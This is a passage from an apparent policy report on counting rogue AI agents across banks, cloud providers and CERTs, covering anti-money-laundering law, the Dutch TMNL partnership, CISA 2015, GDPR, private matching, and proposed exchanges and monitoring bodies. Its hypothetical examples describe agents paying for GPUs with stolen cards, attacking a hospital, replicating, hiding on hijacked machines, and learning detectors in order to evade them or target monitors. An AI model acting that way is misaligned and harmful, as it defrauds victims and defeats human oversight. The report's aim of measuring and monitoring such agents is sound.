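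A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is one of the few bodies that can legally combine records from competing banks. It can ask an obliged entity for transaction records and normally gets an answer within five working days, or in less than 24 hours in an urgent case. A bank that sends information in good faith is protected from liability, even if no crime took place. An FIU that knew of one stolen card used to pay Cloud A could ask for records of other payments that might be connected.

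A bank reports to the financial intelligence unit (FIU) of the country where it is established, so if an agent used cards from banks in four countries, the reports would go to four FIUs. A bank must also hold a suspicious payment until it has reported the payment and followed any instructions from the FIU. If the FIU has sent none after three working days, the bank may make the payment. When a bank stops a payment that would have opened a cloud account, the agent appears on the bank's list but never on the cloud provider's, which would make a capture-recapture estimate too high.

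National figures aren't currently comparable because reporting rules differ between countries. Van Weyenberg explained that Dutch institutions report "unusual" transactions, including any that meet an objective test such as exceeding a certain amount, and the Dutch FIU then decides which are suspicious. The regulation instead bases reporting on suspicion, so the Dutch total could change sharply when it starts to apply in July 2027, even if crime doesn't change. Figures from different countries should then become easier to compare. The regulation required the EU's new anti-money laundering authority, AMLA, to draft a common reporting format by July 2026 and to issue guidelines on suspicious behaviour by July 2027.

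### What a bank may not reveal

Article 73 of the regulation forbids a bank from telling the customer, or almost anyone else, that it has assessed a transaction, has reported a suspicion or may be carrying out an analysis. The obvious reason is that a criminal who learned of the report could move the money.

The same rule stops a bank from telling a cloud provider that it has reported one of the provider's customers. It would also stop the bank from telling an organisation that only wanted to count agents. The exceptions cover disclosures to supervisors, investigators and prosecutors, and disclosures within one corporate group. Two financial firms involved in the same transaction may also discuss it, if both have duties of professional secrecy and data protection. A firm outside the EU can take part only if its country has equivalent rules.

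The ban covers the report and the analysis, but not an ordinary payment dispute. A cloud provider can therefore still learn that a card was probably stolen, but not that a bank has linked it to three others.

Totals are less sensitive than individual reports. In the same letter of December 2025, the Dutch ministers asked everyone involved in fighting money laundering to supply aggregated, anonymised figures so that they could measure progress. They have set up a group of experts to work out how. Banks could presumably report the number of suspected agents in the same way, once they agreed on a definition. But an analyst can't remove duplicates from two totals. If one bank reports eight suspected agents and another reports four, there could be anywhere from eight to twelve different agents.

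### The Dutch banks that pooled their payments

Five Dutch banks once went much further than exchanging totals. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and De Volksbank set up Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL) in July 2020 (Siegers, 2024, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*). They planned to examine their 10 billion yearly transactions together, because a pattern spread over several banks may look harmless to each of them (NL Times, *Dutch banks want to team up to fight money laundering*).

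TMNL had much of what a count of rogue agents would need. Its members all held the same kind of record, and a joint system could recognise when the same payment appeared in both the sender's and the recipient's bank records. Analysts could also have roughly estimated coverage from the five banks' share of all Dutch payments. But the records would have shown only transactions, not how many agents were behind them.

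The scheme ran into trouble during negotiations over the new EU regulation. The member states' version would have let each country decide whether to allow this kind of sharing. According to Van Weyenberg, the European Parliament rejected this because it wanted the same rules everywhere. The Commission worried that financial firms would move to whichever country interpreted the power most generously. The Netherlands was the only member state that explicitly wanted to keep the national option, which was dropped.

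The final text allows "partnerships for information sharing" under conditions that didn't fit TMNL's design. Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* identifies two main differences from the Dutch approach. The final text limits joint monitoring to high-risk customers and requires supervisors to inspect a partnership before it starts.

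A Dutch newspaper reported in February 2024 that TMNL couldn't continue in its existing form, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. In April, Van Weyenberg told parliament that it could continue if it met every requirement of the regulation. In July, the banks decided to wind TMNL down, three years before the regulation was due to apply. *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (O'Donoghue, 2024) reports that they judged the existing model incompatible with the regulation but planned to explore a new one.

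So the EU still allowed banks to cooperate, but it ruled out looking at everyone's transactions, the feature that made TMNL most useful for measurement. There was a serious argument for ruling it out, since nearly all of those 10 billion transactions belonged to people whom nobody suspected of anything. Both the Dutch privacy authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had objected to the criterion in Dutch law.

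### What the new partnerships can do

Article 75 of the European Union regulation, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), sets the conditions. Only obliged entities and certain public authorities can join these partnerships. A cloud provider or registrar can't join merely because it rents out machines or sells domain names, since neither activity makes it an obliged entity.

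Members may share information only where they strictly need it to check customers or report suspicions. Producing statistics isn't one of the permitted purposes. The information can include a customer's identity, transactions and risk factors, but a member needs the agreement of the financial intelligence unit (FIU) to mention a suspicion it has already reported.

The partnership's coverage would be unstable because members can compare records only of customers who present a higher risk, who fall into certain listed categories, or whose risk the members can't judge without more information. Suppose the 12 cards in the example of 120 instances belong to 12 bank customers, three of whom meet one of these tests. The partnership would see three cards. If the banks revised their risk models and six customers qualified, it would see six, even though the agents' behavior hadn't changed. The partnership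 might never see an agent that stole the card of a customer with a clean record.

Some of the conditions would help an analyst. Members have to record every exchange and make their own assessment instead of relying on another bank's. They can share the output of an automated detector only if people have adequately overseen the process. This oversight should remove some false alarms, but it takes time.

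To avoid duplicate reports, the regulation lets members of a partnership who develop the same suspicion choose one of them to send a single report that names them all. If they report separately, each has to mention the partnership, so the FIU knows the reports may be related. This works less well across borders. If the banks are in three countries, each country's FIU has to receive a report, and somebody would need to match the three.

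According to the Dutch ministers' letter, banks and FIUs from several European countries have been running a pilot in which they exchange information about specific cases under current law and examine what Article 75 might add. The Dutch central bank and other supervisors are writing guidance on the article, while privacy authorities are preparing their own interpretation. The ministers want the two to converge eventually. If they don't, a bank could follow its financial supervisor's guidance and still get into trouble with the privacy authority.

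The consultancy Projective Group is more optimistic in its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025). It counts TMNL as a failure and sees more room for cooperation under the new rules. That may be right for investigating a particular customer, since banks in every member state will have a clear legal basis for cooperating. But the new rules may be worse for counting, because the Dutch banks gave up a broad view of all their customers and may get a much narrower one in return.

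### A US protection that keeps expiring

In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from certain lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. It doesn't require them to share. The law is often called CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency CISA.

The antitrust protection matters because cloud providers are competitors. If three of them met every month to compare customers, they might worry about being accused of collusion. The law makes it safer for them to exchange the address of a machine that is attacking people.

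The protection might not extend to everything a count requires. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes the protected material as cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An attacking address is an obvious example of an indicator, but a monthly total isn't, and neither is a provider's statement that it searched a million accounts and found nothing. An account used to pay for GPUs but not to attack anyone would be a difficult case, because the evidence might suggest an unauthorised agent without suggesting a cyber threat.

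Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he argued that the existing definitions could cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but wanted Congress to update them. His example was distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A company sharing records of suspected rogue agents would have similar reasons to want a clear definition.

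The law may expire before Congress adds one. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports one more lapse since then. Congress has been renewing it for short periods in temporary funding bills, most recently until 11 December 2026.

A ten-year renewal has support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House of Representatives has put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, along with a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision, but the Senate hadn't begun debating its own version of the bill.

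A further short renewal looks more likely. On 5 December, Representative Joe Courtney predicted that Congress would extend temporary funding into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. Earlier temporary funding bills also renewed the sharing law, but the next one might not.

Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change" in how companies share information during this period, though he suspected that the uncertainty had discouraged new organisations from starting to share. The limited change is reassuring for the exchange of warnings, but less so for a monthly count, which depends on knowing who took part each month. If the law lapsed in December and a few cautious providers paused until it returned, the count would fall and then recover even if the number of rogue agents stayed the same.

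### Personal data

An AI agent isn't a person, so data protection law doesn't protect it. But a holder usually can't tell in advance whose records it is looking at. If rogue agents are as rare as in the earlier example of 30 among a million, most of the accounts a detector flags would belong to innocent customers. Even a correctly flagged account may contain a name and card number that the agent stole from someone.

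Holders could replace names and card numbers with codes before sending records to an independent analyst. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts information about an identifiable person as personal data. Lewis Silkin points to *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU's highest court under which coded records may be personal data for the company that created them but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The governments' October proposal would write a clearer version of this rule into the GDPR.

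That could make it much easier to receive coded records, although a cloud provider would still have to follow the GDPR when it created and sent them. But an analyst who can match records well may also be able to identify people. Suppose a cloud provider and a bank convert the same card number into the same code. With only the codes, the analyst sees that two records match. If the bank also sends the customer's town, age and employer to help resolve doubtful matches, the analyst might work out who the customer is, and the records could become personal data again.

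Protecting privacy can thus make linkage less accurate. The exact codes are the safest to share but miss some matches, and the additional details that would catch those matches carry the most legal risk. Missed matches inflate a capture-recapture estimate, so a privacy rule that removed useful fields could change the estimate more than a large change in the actual population would.

### Five instances and the records they leave

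Suppose that one of the 12 accounts at Cloud A in the example of 120 instances runs five instances and is paid for with a card stolen from a Dutch bank's customer. The instances have registered one domain and used it to attack a hospital in Germany. Suppose also that all the organisations are in the EU, that NIS2 covers the hospital, and that it is late 2027, so the new anti-money laundering rules apply.

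| Records | Can they meet? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The payment, at the cardholder's bank and the merchant's bank | Yes, because both handled the same transaction | Between the two banks |
| This customer and those behind the other 11 cards | Only those who meet the risk conditions | In a partnership that supervisors have checked |
| Suspicion reports about several of the cards | Yes, for banks in the same country | At that country's FIU |
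| The disputed charge and the cloud account | Yes, through the normal dispute process | At Cloud A |
| The Dutch bank's suspicion report and the cloud account | Not directly | In a criminal investigation |
| The hospital's report and the cloud account | Yes, if the CERT may pass on the attacking address | At Cloud A |
| The hospital's report and the domain registration | Yes, if the CERT may pass on the domain | At the registrar |

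Cloud A ends up with the most evidence. It can receive the dispute and the attacking address, and it can look inside the account and find five instances. But NIS2 would not require it to tell anyone, because its own service had suffered no significant harm. The German CERT would know of one attack and the Dutch FIU of one suspicious card, but neither would know there were five instances.

A criminal investigation could combine the holders' evidence, because the regulation allows banks to disclose a report to investigators. But it would concern one account and might begin weeks after the agents had moved. Police also have no reason to investigate a random sample of accounts, which an analyst would need to estimate how many agents no holder had detected.

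Five cryptocurrency wallets paid for the 20 instances at Cloud C. An analyst could follow those payments without a bank's permission, but would still need Cloud C to reveal which came from the suspected agents' accounts. An exchange that counts as an obliged entity would have to keep its suspicion reports confidential, just as a bank does.

In the example, the three cloud providers could count all 120 instances, but these reporting laws wouldn't require them to report any. Victims might have to report the attacks they noticed, and payment firms might have to report up to 12 cards.

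### What this secures for a count

None of these laws secures any of the four conditions for comparing the rogue population from month to month. They come closest to providing a common unit of counting. NIS2 has a common trigger for reporting incidents, CIRCIA will soon have one for the United States, and AMLA's format should make reports of suspicious payments more uniform. But counts of incidents and payments can't be converted into counts of agent instances, and each law leaves out agents that cause no serious disruption and commit no obvious crime.

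The single report that a banking partnership can send helps prevent double counting, but only among financial firms within one country. No law described here gives an agent a case number that a bank, a cloud provider and a CERT would all use.

Legal duties make it clearer which organisations should be reporting, so an analyst could at least distinguish an organisation that should have reported but didn't from one outside the reporting scheme. Coverage would remain unknown because organisations cannot report attacks that nobody has noticed. Capture-recapture might provide an estimate, but it requires the record-by-record matching that confidentiality and privacy rules restrict most.

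Upcoming legal changes also make it hard to keep methods stable. CIRCIA could take effect in early 2027, and the anti-money laundering rules change that July. The US sharing law could lapse within days, and the EU may change what companies have to report about data breaches. A series that began in January 2027 could have several breaks in its first year.

Cloud providers have more freedom to share than these restrictions suggest. For the same-day check of accounts described earlier, each provider would need to publish only its total number of rogue instances, not customers' names or banks' confidential reports.

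## Proposals for a pooled count and the objections to them

Monthly totals from cloud providers would cover only rented machines. Several researchers have proposed going further and bringing together evidence from many kinds of holder. They want to detect dangerous agents, not to produce a population time series, but someone who wanted one could argue for pooling like this:

1. No single holder sees enough of the rogue population to measure it.
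2. Someone can match different holders' records of the same agent.
3. Holders will contribute the same kind of data every month.
4. Analysts can estimate the number of agents that no holder reports.
5. Therefore, pooling the records will produce one population time series.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because holders could match every record perfectly and still change their minds about which agents are rogue. The argument also needs a premise that definitions and detectors stay the same, or that analysts can correct for any changes.

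No single holder sees enough to produce the count alone, but this justifies less pooling than it seems to. In the example of 120 instances, Cloud A saw only half, but the three clouds' totals added up to the right answer without records from card networks, registrars or CERTs. Those other records are useful for finding agents that the clouds missed and for estimating how many remain undetected. The case for combining different kinds of record therefore depends on whether anyone can match them and estimate what is missing.

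### The Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange

In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), modelled on the Global Signal Exchange. The exchange would collect signals from AI developers, cloud platforms and other companies whose systems agents use. Its analysts would look for attacks that no member could recognise alone, and warn those at risk.

This membership suits a count better than an ISAC's or the Frontier Model Forum's because it would include the companies whose machines the agents run on. Those companies could notice an agent before it reached a victim, and many victims of the 2026 incidents never noticed anything.

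Mittelsteadt and colleagues leave the structure of the exchange open. A single central exchange could apply one definition and remove duplicates, but it might meet legal and political resistance. Separate national exchanges would be easier to set up but, like the CERTs, would probably give one attack several case numbers. As a compromise, regional exchanges could send their data to one central team of analysts.

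The most useful part of the plan for a count is a system of automatic sensors. It copies CRISP, a programme in which devices installed by electricity companies send network traffic data to a central team in near real time. CRISP covers about 70 per cent of the North American electricity market. The sensors send data even on days when they find nothing, whereas members of ordinary sharing groups choose what to send. Analysts can also estimate what share of the market the sensors cover.

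Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest putting the sensors at the gateways customers use to reach members' AI models. Sensors there would miss agents that run their own model on rented GPUs. Only sensors inside cloud providers' systems could cover those agents.

ACE would also look only for agents that carry out cyberattacks. It would include criminals' obedient agents, which are not rogue, and leave out a rogue agent that paid its bills and attacked nobody.

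The same researchers propose a common standard for public alerts about attacking agents. Recent alerts are hard to compare. Anthropic and Google have named the product involved but not the version of the model, and Anthropic didn't explain how it reached its figure of 80 to 90 per cent automation. The standard would define terms such as "AI agent", and alerts that follow it would give the exact model version and the degree of automation.

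Common definitions would help every holder of evidence count the same thing. A count would also need each alert to give the number of instances, the dates they were active, whether anyone had authorised them, and a case number that later alerts would repeat. Even then, the number of alerts would show only how many cases companies had found and chosen to publish.

### A monitoring body outside the companies

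Bollinger and colleagues are warier of industry. They regard AI companies as interested parties whose safety disclosures need the same scrutiny as any other self-reporting. In June 2026 they proposed an international monitoring body independent of AI companies and of any single government. Philanthropists would provide most of the money, about $50 million for the first two to three years.

The body would be federated, so governments, universities, charities and individuals could contribute evidence from public sources. Bollinger and colleagues compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's system for gathering public information about nuclear activity, and to networks that watch for disease outbreaks. The body would record minor misbehaviour as well as serious cases, since small incidents may give early warning of larger ones.

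People searching public sources without access to company files would help a count mainly by providing a separate list for capture-recapture, since they are more independent than two companies that warn each other. But the number of agents they found would depend on how many people were searching that month, just as the Loss of Control Observatory's figures depend on who posts screenshots. The body could reduce this dependence by having a fixed group repeat the same searches every month and reporting that group's results separately.

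Bollinger and colleagues admit that a body without legal powers couldn't obtain the most revealing records. They rate the chances of spotting an agent's unexpected replication as low for an outside observer and high for someone with regulatory access.

### Compulsory access to cloud and billing records

Bollinger and colleagues think cloud and model providers are unlikely to share these records voluntarily, and that only regulation will make them do so in the long run. They suggest mandatory reporting and a right for trusted outsiders to audit the companies.

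A right to audit would improve a count more than another duty to report would. A company can report only the rogue agents it has noticed, whereas an auditor can also inspect accounts that nobody suspects and so measure how many the company misses. Sampling all accounts at random would be inefficient if, as in the earlier example, only 30 in a million are rogue.

An auditor could instead concentrate on customers who rent machines powerful enough to run a large model. Suppose there are 20,000 such accounts and they include 24 of the 30 rogue ones. Inspecting a random quarter of them, or 5,000 accounts, would find about six, and multiplying by four gives the correct 24. But the sample could easily contain anywhere from two to ten by chance, which would give estimates from 8 to 40. The count would also miss the six rogue accounts on smaller machines.

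The auditor would also have looked inside about 4,994 innocent customers' machines. That is a serious intrusion just to produce a statistic, and none of the laws discussed earlier provides for it.

### Labels for legitimate agents

An agent ID is a label that shows that an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, in some versions, which agent it is. Chan and colleagues discuss several forms, including IDs that an agent presents when it uses an online service. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want agents to have IDs that the recipient can verify cryptographically, starting with agents that deal with critical infrastructure.

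IDs, like the tags on agents' payments, would help mainly by ruling out legitimate agents. The cloud provider's detector described earlier raised 27 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If legitimate agents caused 800 of the false alarms and the provider could use their IDs to clear them, 227 alarms would remain, and 12 per cent of those would be correct, up from less than 3 per cent. The provider could then realistically investigate them all.

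Honest agents would adopt IDs gradually, which could distort a trend. If IDs cleared 200 false alarms in January and 800 in December, the remaining alarms would fall from 827 to 227 even though the rogue population hadn't changed. The provider would have to count confirmed cases instead of alarms.

A valid ID doesn't prove that an agent is still acting within its authority. But a hijacked agent might keep its ID, which would help with the count because two companies could tell that they had dealt with the same agent.

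### Counting shared records without revealing the lists

Holders can compare their records without putting them in one database. A method called private set intersection lets two holders see which entries their lists share without revealing the others. One version reveals only the number of matches.

Suppose a cloud provider has flagged four payment cards and a payment firm has flagged three. They use the same rule to turn each card number into a smaller number, which gives the cloud provider 12, 25, 37 and 61, and the payment firm 25, 61 and 90. Each company then chooses a secret key, 3 for the cloud provider and 7 for the payment firm. To scramble a number, each company raises it to the power of its key, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder.

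| Whose card | Number | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 12 | 11 | 29 |
| Cloud provider | 25 | 71 | 54 |
| Cloud provider | 37 | 52 | 81 |
| Cloud provider | 61 | 34 | 75 |
| Payment firm | 25 | 78 | 54 |
| Payment firm | 61 | 18 | 75 |
| Payment firm | 90 | 72 | 53 |

The method works because a card that both firms have flagged ends up as the same number no matter which firm's key scrambles it first.

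1. The cloud provider scrambles its four numbers and sends the payment firm 11, 71, 52 and 34.
2. The payment firm scrambles them again with its own key, shuffles them and sends back 81, 54, 29 and 75.
3. The payment firm scrambles its own three numbers and sends 72, 78 and 18.
4. The cloud provider scrambles these with its key and gets 53, 54 and 75.
5. The cloud provider sees that 54 and 75 are in both sets, so the firms have two cards in common.

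The cloud provider can't tell which two of its cards matched, because the payment firm shuffled them. The payment firm has seen only scrambled numbers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long, because anyone could work out keys as small as the ones in this example. With lists of 60 and 40 and an overlap of 12, the two firms could reach the earlier estimate of 200 rogue accounts without exchanging customers' names.

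Computing power isn't the obstacle. *PrivacyGo* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok researchers built for advertising, which processed two million records with three types of identifier in about two minutes. The system tries the most reliable identifier first, removes the records that match, then tries the next identifier on the rest. It could therefore match two records by email address when the card numbers differ. But it matches each record only once, which doesn't suit cards and cloud accounts.

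Even the size of the overlap can reveal who is on another party's list. If a bank adds one customer to its list and the overlap rises from 12 to 13, the bank learns that the cloud provider has flagged that customer. Du and colleagues tried known attacks of this general kind on an earlier system, and the success rate rose from 2.5 per cent to 6.6 per cent when the data contained four types of identifier.

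Their remedy is for both sides to add dummy entries, which makes the exact overlap uncertain. The uncertainty is negligible for an advertiser with a million matches but serious when there are only 12. If the reported overlap could be off by five either way, the estimate of 200 could be anywhere from 141 to 343. The dummy entries would therefore make the count least accurate while rogue agents were still rare, when an early warning would be most useful.

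Private matching also prevents anyone from checking a doubtful match by hand, because nobody sees both records. A holder could submit a false or incomplete list without the other holder noticing.

The task grows quickly with more holders. *Subset-Reach Estimation in Cross-Media Measurement* (2023) points out that the audiences of P publishers can overlap in 2^P combinations, and that analysts often know the size of only some of them. In the example of 120 instances, 14 holders had records, so there are 16,384 possible combinations for only 30 cloud accounts. Analysts would have to group the holders into a few lists, such as cloud providers, payment firms and CERTs.

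So holders can match records privately where they share an exact identifier, but cryptography can't supply a missing one.

### What pooling did for payments

Two projects at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, used artificial data to test how much pooling improves the detection of money laundering. The test data from the first phase covered six countries, 29 financial institutions and more than 155,000 accounts, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. According to the Hub's *Project Aurora*, analysing payments across institutions detected up to three times as much laundering as the usual separate monitoring and cut false positives by up to 80 per cent.

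*Project Hertha*, a later project by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, had more modest results. It simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. Banks working alone found 44 per cent of the illicit accounts. The payment system, which could trace money between all the banks but had less data on each customer, found 39 per cent. When the banks also used the payment system's findings, they found 12 per cent more illicit accounts than they had alone, or about 49 per cent of the total. For types of scheme absent from the software's training data, the improvement was 26 per cent.

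Hertha supports the premise that no single holder sees enough, but about half of the illicit accounts went undetected even after the data were pooled. Rogue agents would probably be harder to find. In the simulation, 1 per cent of accounts were illicit, more than 300 times the share in the example of 30 rogue accounts among a million. The software also worked far better when trained on confirmed past cases, which don't yet exist for self-sustaining agents.

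The results also show why a system that is good at detecting crime may be poor at measuring how much there is. To compare systems fairly, the researchers had each one flag the riskiest 1 per cent of accounts. If crime had doubled, each system would still have flagged 1 per cent. The flags would help measure crime only after banks had investigated them and reported which were correct.

Successful pooling would also break the continuity of an existing series. The count would rise by 12 per cent if pooling worked as in Hertha, or triple if it had the largest effect Aurora found, so holders would need to run the old and new methods side by side at first.

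### What advertisers learned about counting audiences

Advertisers have gone further with real data. They want to know how many different people saw a campaign, but adding a broadcaster's audience to a video site's counts some people twice. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) developed a shared framework called Halo to deal with this. According to WFA, a model assigns broadcasters' and platforms' records to "virtual people" and an encrypted calculation combines the results, so the companies don't need a common ID for each viewer.

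Work on Origin, the British version, began in 2019, and any advertiser could use the core service from July 2025 by contributing to its costs, according to Cross-Kovoor (2025) in *ISBA’s Origin Opens Up to the Market as Beta Trial Ends*. By the end of 2025 it covered more than 60 per cent of the UK advertising market by spending, according to Green (2025) in *Next steps for Halo and cross-media measurement in 2026*. ISBA's *Origin completes initial phase of independent audits* (2025) reports that three outside firms have checked different parts of the system.

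Origin is good evidence that competing companies can contribute to one count without exchanging their customer lists. But its designers can use a panel, a group of people whose viewing is measured across different media, to check how audiences overlap. A count of rogue agents would have no panel because the agents wouldn't volunteer for one. The nearest substitute would be harmless test agents run by a trusted organisation on participating clouds. If the clouds found 20 out of 50, their detection rate would be 40 per cent, though only for agents that behaved like the test ones.

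Viewers also don't change channels to avoid being counted, and advertisers have a commercial reason to pay for the count. Yet Advanced Television's *CIMM, WFA to review cross-media measurement in Europe* (2026) reports that nobody has found a sustainable way to fund this kind of measurement. It's less clear who, other than governments and charities, would pay for a monthly count of rogue agents.

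### Why companies might stay away

The reasons companies hold back from existing sharing groups would also apply to a pooled count. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that companies may want to protect proprietary information, but cite the Global Signal Exchange as proof that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft will build shared institutions to deal with a serious problem.

The example of companies reporting scammers is weaker than it looks, because scammers are outsiders and reporting them makes a company appear responsible. A rogue agent may be the company's own model or a paying customer, so reporting it can make the company look careless.

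Companies might be more willing if nobody could see their individual figures. Cloud A has 60 rogue instances, Cloud B has 40 and Cloud C has 20. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts:

- Cloud A reports 60 + 500 − 700 = −140.
- Cloud B reports 40 − 500 + 300 = −160.
- Cloud C reports 20 − 300 + 700 = 420.

The secret numbers cancel out, so the reports add up to the correct total of 120, but no report shows how many instances its company found.

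Hiding each company's figure protects companies from embarrassment but makes the count harder to maintain. If a fourth company joins a pool of three, analysts need one total for the original three and another for all four, and subtracting one from the other reveals the new member's figure. New members could join in groups to avoid this. The method also can't stop a company from reporting too few agents, and it makes underreporting harder to detect.

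If participation is voluntary, the premise that holders of the evidence will contribute steadily is therefore the weakest of the four. It would be much more plausible if the law required them to report every month, even when their count is zero, and especially if they were randomly audited.

### What a pooled database would expose

A database of suspicious accounts, payments and conversations would be valuable to spies and criminals. Bollinger and colleagues warn that it might also attract an AI system that saw the monitoring body as a threat. If agents learned how the detectors worked, they could adapt to avoid them, and the count would fall even if the number of rogue agents had not.

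The database could also give its owner a great deal of power over innocent people. Chan and colleagues raise concerns that making agents more visible could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A government that gained access to find rogue agents might later use the database to watch journalists or political opponents.

These objections are strong against a central store of raw records but much weaker against a count, which needs far less data than an investigation. Holders could keep their records, use private matching to measure overlaps and publish only totals. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend researching how little sharing would still allow detection. ACE's sensors could collect far more than a count requires, so people who want only a count should not have to accept the whole exchange.

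### Agents that move away or were never visible

Agents could respond to a pooled count by moving to companies that don't take part in it. ACE's proposed membership might encourage this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want broad participation, but they also see advantages in a small group whose members trust one another. A small group would probably share better warnings but cover fewer agents.

Decoys and checks on the members' share of the GPU market can help reveal such a move. Auditors with legal powers could also inspect smaller providers at random and without notice, so no provider would be a reliable hiding place. But their powers would stop at the border, and an agent can rent a machine abroad as easily as at home.

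Agents that run open-weight models on private or hijacked hardware are harder to count. Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that such independently run agents would remain difficult to observe under any scheme. Zhou and Freeman's tests on household devices suggest that they could become a large part of the population. If so, an exchange of cloud and model companies could have excellent data on a shrinking share of rogue agents.

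This objection has no good statistical reply, because capture-recapture can't estimate the number of agents that had no chance of appearing on a list. The premise that analysts can estimate the unreported remainder is false for those agents. The honest response is to narrow the claim by publishing a series of "rogue instances on rented machines at participating providers" instead of "rogue agents".

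### Several partial series instead of one total

If each kind of evidence covers a different part of the population, analysts could publish a separate series for each, with its own unit and method, instead of one combined total. One series might count instances on rented machines, another the accounts that model providers closed, another the agents that reached a fixed set of decoys, and another the attacks that victims reported.

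An invented example shows what a single total can hide:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances found on rented machines | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| Instances on hijacked machines that reached decoys | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 420 | 340 | 280 |

The total falls by a third. But if cloud providers find half of the agents on rented machines, while the decoys detect only one in a hundred of those on hijacked machines, the true population triples, from 2,800 in January (800 + 2,000) to 8,400 in March (400 + 8,000). The total falls anyway because it gives most weight to the agents that are easiest to find. Anyone looking at the two series separately would see that rented machines were becoming less important and that something was growing quickly elsewhere.

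Advertisers have reached a similar view after years of conflicting figures. Advanced Television's *Study* (2026) describes a survey of 197 senior marketers in the United States. Jon Watts, who runs one of the organisations behind the survey, said advertisers wanted "clarity about how different truths relate" more than a single source of truth. But 43 per cent of those surveyed considered cross-platform measurement a major or severe barrier, so many separate figures are also a burden.

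Partial series also can't show how large the whole population is, which a government may need to know before it decides how much to spend. People could quote whichever series suited them, as they did with botnets. Publishing all the series on the same day, with a note on what each one leaves out, would make selective quoting harder but not impossible.

Separate series also let analysts produce a total later. If test agents or audits show what share of rogue agents each method finds, analysts can rescale the old figures and add them up, as long as those shares haven't changed much. They can't correct a total this way if it was built from changing sources without a record of each source's contribution. In a small example of such record-keeping, Google's *Cross-media reach between linear TV and digital* tells advertisers that the method for counting unique viewers changed on 13 January 2026,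 and that rerunning an older report may produce different numbers.
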